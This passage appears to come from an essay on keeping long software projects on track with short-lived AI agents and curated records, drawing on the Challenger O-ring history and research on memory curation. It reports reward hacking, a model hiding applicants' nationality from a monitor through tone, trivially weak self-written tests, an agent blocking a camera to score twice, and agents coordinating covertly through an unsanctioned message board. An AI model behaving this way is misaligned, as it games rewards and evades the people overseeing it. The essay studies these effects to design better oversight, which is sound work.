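Logging observations doesn't guarantee that people will interpret them well. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped from one of the solid rocket boosters because rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of these seals in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

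The O-rings were not supposed to be damaged by hot gas at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. In the following years, engineers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found more erosion, then soot that had blown past the first ring, and in 1985 damage to the second ring behind it. They analysed and documented these findings and discussed them in formal reviews, and the shuttle continued to fly.

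Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Each time the engineers accepted some damage, they came to expect it, so the next finding had to be worse to seem alarming. In her account, they were under pressure to keep flying but followed the procedures for assessing risk, which led them to accept more and more damage, and they did not knowingly break safety rules to keep to the schedule.

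Many of the people involved had worked on the boosters for years, and they had seen, measured and recorded the anomaly. But they came to judge new damage largely against damage they had already accepted, as workers do when each one overwrites the baseline. The original rule still existed, but they no longer used it to decide what counted as a problem.

They also failed to connect some of the data. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that cold could keep the O-rings from sealing, and the company at first recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). But the engineers could not convince NASA's managers that the damage was linked to temperature, and Thiokol's management withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission on the accident later pointed out that a comparison of damage and temperature had left out the flights without damage. Including them made the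 pattern much clearer, because all four of the coldest flights had shown damage, but only three of the roughly 20 warmer ones had.

A log of near misses would have had the same gap, because it would have left out the uneventful readings. Workers should also record the days when the customer totals match, because their successors need those days for comparison to see that the totals differ only after guest orders.

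### Would a persistent agent notice more?

A second case from Naur supports using a persistent agent. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The company's programmers who diagnosed faults in it had worked on the system full-time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documents that would be useful. The groups who ran the individual installations had documentation and full guidance, but regularly had problems that the company's programmers could easily resolve.

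Some studies of staff turnover are consistent with this. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects* (Mockus, 2010) found that recent departures from a large software project were associated with a higher probability of customer-reported defects. *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault et al., 2015) found that activity by newcomers from outside the project was associated with lower quality in the five projects it examined.

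Neither study can rule out that people leave because a project is already going badly, or that newcomers receive different work from established developers. Both measured software quality in general, and neither showed whether the people who stayed noticed slow drift. The studies give some reason to expect that a project loses something when its people leave, but they don't show how much of the loss better records could prevent.

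The O-ring case suggests a disadvantage of keeping the same agent on a project. An agent that has helped extend the meaning of `customer` 30 times may find the 31st extension natural, while a newcomer who has just read the original definition might object. Group A, unlike the booster engineers, had not taken part in the changes it judged. It kept the original design in mind and saw the later additions as an outsider.

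A persistent agent would therefore probably notice more when a change conflicts with an idea it still holds, or when it remembers three small oddities and can connect them. It might notice less when it has approved each step itself. None of these studies compares the two effects directly, and which one is larger may depend on whether the agent regularly returns to a fixed baseline.

### Reporting small things

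A near-miss report describes an event that could have caused harm but did not. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator since 1976, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. Such a system encourages people to record smaller problems, so the worker who sees a difference of 12 customers would be less likely to dismiss it.

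A lower threshold for reporting can matter a great deal when it takes several entries to reveal a pattern. Suppose 20 workers come across a symptom of the drift over 1,000 changes, and a reader needs at least three reports to suspect a common cause. The chance of three or more reports is about 32 percent if each worker has a 10 percent chance of reporting, and more than 99.9 percent if each has a 50 percent chance.

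With myopic agents, the project can make such a report part of the ticket, for instance by requiring a line on anything the worker saw and could not explain, including the numbers. The project may need to enforce this. Burke observed in several projects that agents neglected the files meant to keep a design consistent, such as grammars and data schemas, and that a person had to intervene each time. Too many trivial reports would also bury the useful ones, so someone has to read them.

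### Readers with no feature to build

A periodic reader is a worker whose only task is to compare old entries. This role suits myopic workers especially well because finding the connection between changes 140, 390 and 700 is their present task, so they don't need to care about the future. The reader still needs a way to narrow the search. A thousand entries form 499,500 pairs, but if 40 of them involve data that passes between services two and five, those 40 form only 780 pairs. The reader can use the module boundaries in the design document to group entries this way, even when the entries use different words.

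Burke tried something similar with two Claude sessions acting as critics, separate from any particular program. Both found faults and suggested improvements, including places where the prose and the code no longer matched. The second critic, whom Burke had asked to take inspiration from more unruly writers, found more bugs. Burke presents this as an anecdote, not a controlled result. It suggests that a session without a feature to finish can notice things that builders have missed, and that using critics with different instructions may be worthwhile.

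Such a reader can also adopt earlier verdicts because others did, or accept a baseline that has shifted over time. To guard against this, project members can share the original definitions and logged observations first, and the earlier verdicts only after the reader has reached a conclusion.

### Measuring again

When nobody has noticed an anomaly, new measurements can help where reports and readers cannot, because they produce evidence without a worker first having to notice something odd.

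An independent measurement can break a cascade, which rests on very few checks no matter how many people have joined it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when a check's result occasionally becomes public. If checks are right 75 percent of the time, a group of 1,000 people has an 81 percent chance of ending in the right cascade without public results. The chance rises to 86 percent with an average of one public result per 1,000 people, and to 98 percent with ten. Ten independent measurements in the shared log could therefore help more than hundreds of additional verdicts.

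Monperrus tested whether old observations were still true. From his sessions with coding agents between February and October 2026, he sampled 400 probes, which are small programs the agents had run to find something out, and ran them again. Most could not produce a useful result, for example because they needed access that the test environment lacked. Of the 109 that could, 78 produced the same result as before and 31 showed that something had changed, such as an upgraded tool or a data file that had grown.

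Older findings were not clearly less reliable. Findings still held for 8 of 12 probes less than 30 days old, 31 of 40 between 30 and 90 days old, and 39 of 57 older ones. These are small numbers from one developer's work, and the test excluded probes that needed a network. But if the pattern is general, rechecking a random sample or rechecking after every relevant upgrade would be better than rechecking only the oldest entries.

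A later worker can easily repeat a measurement only if an earlier one saved the procedure. Of 41 repositories written entirely by agents, 33 had no test suite, even though Monperrus had asked for tests in the agents' standing instructions.

For the field `customer`, a program could pick 100 random customers from service two each week and look them up in service five. If 2 percent have no counterpart there, the probability of finding at least one of them is

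1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

At 0.5 percent, a single sample would succeed only 39 percent of the time, but four weekly samples together would succeed about 87 percent of the time. This works even if nobody suspects guest orders. Someone must still choose the comparison in advance, as with the running sum of milliseconds, but the design document can list every field that crosses a module boundary, and the program can sample them all.

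Even that would miss some changes of meaning. Both services might mark the same customers "inactive", but service two might refuse their orders while service five uses the label only to record that they haven't bought anything lately. Every sampled record would match, so a worker would have to read how each service uses the word to find the difference.

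## Who keeps the record

A worker can find out that two services use `customer` differently only if the right entries reach it. The curator is the person, agent or program that decides what to add to the record, what to shorten and what to remove. Some would object that a project which replaces its persistent agent with records brings that agent back in this role. The argument has four steps:

1. The record of a long project grows beyond what a short-lived worker can read.
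2. Someone therefore has to select what each worker sees.
3. The selection shapes what every later worker believes and does.
4. If the selection leans the same way for long enough, it steers the project.

### Testing the argument

In a large project, the record can become too long to fit in its readers' context windows. If each of 1,000 changes leaves a note of 300 words, or about 400 tokens, the notes total 400,000 tokens, which is too many for a context window of 200,000 tokens but fits into one of a million. The notes from 10,000 changes would fit into neither. The running sum of milliseconds remains a single number, however, so this problem affects the archive and not the few quantities that a project tracks.

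Giving agents only a few stored memories can be useful even when there is room for more. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tested memory shared by several agents. On the coding benchmark KodCode, the agents scored best with one stored memory per task and role, and slightly worse with more. On a set of planning problems, they scored best with two. The selection also favoured recent memories. Depending on the setting, the median age of the memories that agents received was 4.2 to 15.8 percent of the length of the task series. If agents had created memories at a steady rate and received them at random, the median would have been about 19 percent. A preference for recent memories makes agents less likely to receive a starting value such as the 800 ms, which is always among the oldest.

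But a rule such as "show the newest 200 lines" can select entries without an agent, and so can a search program that ranks them.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the third step with a user who adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained memory manager treats this as a contradiction, deletes the entry for Buddy and adds one for Scout. An agent that relies on this record can't know that the user has two dogs. A curator has the most power over things that nobody can measure again, such as an agreed limit or the reason for a decision.

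The last step requires a consistent lean. Suppose each round of curation moves the project by one unit, either towards new features or towards keeping the services fast. If 100 curators choose independently and both directions are equally likely, most of the moves cancel, and the project typically ends about √100 = 10 units from where it began. If each curator has a 60 percent chance of favouring features, the project moves by an average of

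100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 20 units

towards features. After 400 rounds, the two figures are 20 and 80.

Such a bias can persist without a persistent agent. A hundred separate sessions of the same language model probably share its habits, and a fixed rule is biased the same way every time. The argument therefore shows that something persistent will influence a long project through its record, but this could be a habit or a rule rather than an agent.

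### Information, authority and aims

The argument also treats three different things as one:

- Lasting information means that facts from early in the project remain available later.
- Lasting authority means that the same person, agent or rule keeps deciding what goes into the record.
- Lasting aims mean that the curator chooses today's edits for the sake of their effects on the project months later.

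A log file can hold information for ten years without having any aims. A program that maintains the running sum and blocks changes when the sum passes 32 ms has both information and authority. Its designers had an aim, but the program never gives up anything now to gain something later.

An agent that reads the whole archive is a harder case. Under the objective of Farquhar and colleagues, it still maximises only the present reward plus the overseer's approval. The archive gives the agent more facts to act on but adds no later reward to what it maximises, so it creates no new incentive to control the project's future. The agent could still have long-term aims from some other source, and the archive would then make them easier to pursue.

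A record can also contain a written aim. If it says "Always prefer new features to speed", workers who follow instructions will serve that aim for months, although none of them has a goal beyond the current ticket. The team can, however, read the sentence and delete it.

### Four kinds of curator

| Curator | Detecting drift | Long-term influence |
|---|---|---|
| One long-lived agent | Can connect entries from different months, but may get used to changes it has approved | Strong if it has lasting aims or habits |
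| A succession of myopic agents | Can make the comparisons its task calls for, but may lose facts at each change of curator | No agent plans ahead, but shared habits can add up |
| Fixed rules | Reliable for quantities chosen in advance, blind to everything else | Constant and predictable, and set by whoever wrote the rules |
| A human | Can ask what an entry means and why it matters, but can read only a little | Strong and lasting, but colleagues can question or replace the person |

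A long-lived agent is similar to a succession of agents with a shared record, because it also works from notes and summaries that need curation. It has a continuity that the succession lacks if it keeps private notes that no one else can read or change. But if it works only from the shared record, replacing it with a new session of the same model may make little difference.

For known quantities, a simple rule can do better than a capable agent. A rule to keep the newest 200 lines would eventually drop the 800 ms entry, but a rule to keep the first and latest timings would always preserve it, in only two lines. Neither rule would detect that `customer` had acquired a second meaning.

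A human with enough time could notice that. But reading 1,000 entries at one minute each takes almost 17 hours, so a human curator of a large project will mostly read what agents have already selected. The project is usually meant to serve the human's lasting aims, which is a good reason to leave decisions about limits and baselines to a person.

### A tidy record that hides drift

A curator can hide the slowdown of the five services without meaning to. Suppose the workers object when a request takes over 40 ms longer than the recorded time. After change 20, the record contains two entries, "Complete request 800 ms" and "Complete request 840 ms". The curator has instructions to remove contradictions and keep the current value, so it deletes the 800 ms entry. It likewise deletes the older entry after changes 40, 60, 80 and 100. No worker ever sees an increase of more than 40 ms, but a request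 now takes 1,000 ms.

Careless workers can move a baseline in the same way, but here every worker left the old entry in place. By the usual standards, all five edits improved the record. After each edit, the remaining entry was true, current and brief, and anyone who asked how long a request took would have got the right answer.

An agent that wanted to conceal the slowdown could have made the same edits, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether the curator meant harm. Clearer wording, such as "Complete request before change 1: 800 ms", would have helped. That entry doesn't contradict a later one of 840 ms, so a curator following the same instructions would have had no reason to delete it.

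### Rewarding later results

A curator's training partly determines whether it learns to keep such an entry. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move from managing memory with prompts and rules of thumb to training systems to manage it by reinforcement learning. According to *CMI-Mem* (2026), developers have rewarded memory managers for correct answers to later questions, for following handwritten rules, and for how well their memories support answers to artificial questions about single sessions.

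Yan and colleagues used later questions to train a memory manager. For each new piece of information, the manager adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. A separate answering agent, which stays unchanged during this training, then uses the memory to answer a question. The manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained their system on 152 questions about long conversations and tested it on 1,307 others. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it scored 62.7 out of 100, as judged by a language model, compared with 45.7 for mem0. They also trained the answering agent, so better curation accounts for only part of the gain.

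A curator trained like this would keep the 800 ms only if it helped answer the training questions. Deleting it would lose the reward on "How much slower is a request than at the start?" but not on "How long does a request take?"

Other researchers reward curators for results over several tasks. *EASE* (2026) trains a curator of skills, which are written procedures that agents reuse. Other agents, which do not learn during the training, work through a series of related tasks, so a skill stored after one task can improve the results of later ones. *SkillOS* (2026) also rewards curation based on the results of later tasks, combined with intermediate rewards.

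This kind of training could teach a curator to keep a baseline if the drift lowers the reward before the series ends. It also rewards the curator for steering later workers toward whatever the reward measures. If the reward counted finished tickets, a warning that made worker 95 stop to speed up another service would lower it, so the curator might learn to leave out such warnings. Nobody seems to have tested this in a software project.

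Working out which edits deserve credit is also hard. According to *AtomMem* (2026), reinforcement learning usually spreads credit evenly over all the actions in a task, and a clear method for valuing each memory entry "remains elusive". An entry that prevents a failure at change 101 may therefore receive no more credit than entries that made no difference.

### Rewarding each edit

In *DeltaMem*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to training on later questions because the rewards are too sparse and the questions can't cover every entry. They instead score the memory right after each session. To do this, they generate artificial conversations, each with a list of the changes it should cause in the memory.

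The scoring leaves aside entries that the curator's memory and the target memory have in common. It pairs the remaining entries by similarity of meaning and gives each pair a score, which is the share of the target entry's keywords that appear in the curator's version. If M is the sum of these scores, then

precision = M / (number of entries only in the curator's memory)

recall = M / (number of entries only in the target)

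and the main part of the reward is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the target has two new entries, "The request time rose from 800 to 840 ms", with the keywords 800 and 840, and "The limit is still 1,000 ms". The curator writes only "The request time is 840 ms". This matches the first target entry and contains one of its two keywords, so M is 0.5. Precision is 0.5/1, recall is 0.5/2, and the reward is about 0.33. If the target had contained only the current time of 840 ms, the same edit would have earned a reward of 1. The person or model that writes the targets therefore has to foresee which details will be needed later, but the curator doesn't.

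This reward does not depend on anything that happens after the session, so it gives the curator little reason to influence later workers. It also does not guarantee good records. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score for updating existing memories from 31.8 to 41.5 out of 100, which still leaves many errors. In a test over 25 sessions, all the methods compared became less accurate as sessions accumulated.

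Zhang, Huang and colleagues report higher scores for *DeltaMem* than for *Memory-R1* on the same set of conversations. But the two systems used different answering models, and *DeltaMem* was already ahead before its training, so the result doesn't show that rewarding each edit works better.

### Approval without results

A project could also reward each edit immediately and add an overseer's approval to the reward, as in MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

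The setting most like curation involved loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

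With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and questioned the same figures when the applicant was English. The monitor rarely objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decision often changed. With MONA it did not, because the reward for the decision no longer influenced how the model learned to write the summary.

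In the second setting, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were so simple almost any program would pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests. In the third setting, a small grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, but a MONA agent did not.

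The results depended on where the approval came from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen model make the decision and rewarded the summary based on the result. The summaries again began to convey nationality. *Memory-R1* has a similar structure, because it rewards the curator based on a frozen answering agent's success. When the questions have factual answers, the curator can usually influence that agent best by telling it the truth. But when the reward measures something less exact, such as progress on a project, the curator may learn to influence its successors in ways nobody intended.

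Farquhar and colleagues consider approval safest when overseers predict how an action would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. A curator's overseers could likewise ask whether they would want an entry in the record if they took over the project the next day.

MONA alone would not prevent the curator from deleting the 800 ms figure. It addresses plans that need several steps, but each deletion is a single edit, so the overseer has to recognise the harm when it happens. The curator still has an incentive to make its edits look good to the overseer.

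Human overseers could not judge every edit in a busy project, so a team might train a model to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a learned overseer in the grid world. In the data from the original experiment, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA when the approval was exact. With the learned overseer, the agent in Heath's best run also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with exact approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million, so longer training might have given better results. A curator trained in this way could be harmless but do very little of its job.

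### Incentives that return through selection

Even a curator trained only on its current reward can learn to act for later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news service that predicts clicks can improve its results by getting better at predicting or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

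A curator works from workers' notes, and workers probably model those notes on the existing record. If the curator removes every mention of request times, later workers may stop recording them, which would make their notes easier to summarise.

The researchers call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. They tested this with a repeated game that also fits curation. At each step, the curator either keeps an old timing or drops it. If it keeps the timing, it loses half a point now but gains a full point at the next step. It also loses half a point at every step, whatever it does. A curator that always drops the timing averages −0.5 per step, and one that always keeps it averages 0. One trained only on its current reward should always drop it, and ordinary myopic learners did learn the equivalent.

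The researchers then trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's training was as short-sighted as before, but many now gave up points to gain more at the next step, because the selection had favoured learners whose earlier choices had paid off. Q-learning, a standard training method, sometimes had this effect even without selection. In three of five runs, the learner chose the long-term option about 80 to 90 percent of the time because it mistook benefits of its previous action for benefits of its current one.

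In this example, the project needs to keep the timing. But selection would favour any edit that raises later scores, including one that makes workers overlook something that isn't scored. If a company rewards curators for single edits and then adopts the version whose projects finished the most tickets, it selects in much the same way, perhaps without thinking of it as training.

### Myopic parts in a far-sighted whole

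A system made of myopic parts can pursue long-term goals. Suppose one worker writes a plan, another carries out the next item, and a third compares the result with the plan and lists the differences. A curator keeps the plan at the top of the record. None of them gives weight to what happens after their own task, but together they pursue the plan for months and correct departures from it.

A chain of workers who pass on a running sum detects a drift that no single worker could see. Detecting drift with myopic workers therefore requires making the whole system less myopic, at least in this respect. The same arrangement would pursue a bad plan as persistently as a good one.

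Supporters of such systems can reply that people can inspect a readable record in a way they can't inspect a mind. If everyone in an organisation only does their assigned task, an observer can tell what the organisation is doing by following the messages between them. The team can also change one sentence of the plan and see how the next worker reacts. Finding and editing a single aim inside a neural network is much harder.

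The loan experiment is evidence against relying on this too much, because the monitor missed what the summaries conveyed even though anyone could read them. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so mentioning nationality would have been rewarded. The model still conveyed it only through tone, probably because it had tended to avoid the subject before training. A record could therefore contain hidden signals even if nobody had punished a curator for being open.

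A team can inspect only the records it knows about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

The team can learn more by testing how the record affects workers than by reading it. It could plant a known drift in a copy of the project, then give some workers the curated record and others the original entries. If the second group noticed the drift much more often, the curation would be removing something important, whatever the curator's reasons. This test requires extra runs and covers only the kinds of drift the team thinks to plant.

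### Limits on a curator's power

Rotating curators gives each one less to gain from shaping the future. Krueger and colleagues tested a version called context swapping, in which learners move between copies of an environment, so that what one learner does for the future benefits the next. In a repeated game, this reduced long-term behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, although it remained as high as 20 percent in some cases with few learners. Swapping did not work well in a simulation of news recommendations, where selection had made users' interests change faster.

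The method works by giving the benefit to a rival, so it needs several curators whose results someone compares. A single project with successive curators may have no rivals. Rotation also removes the reward for good investments, such as a clear baseline, and each new curator has to learn the project again. If all the curators are sessions of the same model, rotation won't change their 60 percent lean towards features.

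Dividing the curator's powers makes it harder for one bad judgement to shape the record. One agent could propose deletions, another could approve them, and a third could look for drift in the original entries. This takes more work, and information can get lost between the agents. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini manage memory as a single agent, the system scored 72.9 on questions about long conversations. Mem0, which uses the same model but splits the job into stages, scored 57.9. However, mem0 divides the work itself, and adding a second agent that can only veto might lose less information. The veto helps only if the second agent judges differently from the first. Another session of the same model, with the same instructions to keep the record tidy, would probably approve the deletion of the 800 ms.

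A visible edit history shows what each curator changed and lets the team reverse it, much as an append-only log does for ordinary entries. The main drawback is the time it takes to read. Checking 50 edits a week at two minutes each takes 100 minutes. If five of those edits remove a number, a date or a limit, checking only those takes ten minutes and still covers the deletion of the 800 ms. The reviewer would not see observations the curator kept out of the record, so workers need a place to file them where the curator can't reject them.

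Protected baselines are the most direct defence against the five harmless-looking edits. They are pinned entries that the curator can't change or delete, and replacing one requires approval. Someone has to choose which entries to protect, and an outdated baseline causes unnecessary objections until someone approves a new one.

Whoever approves new baselines has lasting authority over the project, even if all the other curators are temporary. With about twenty protected entries that change a few times a year, a person could approve the changes in a few hours and leave the rest of the record to short-lived agents. That person would need to know why each entry is there, so the reasons have to be protected along with the numbers.
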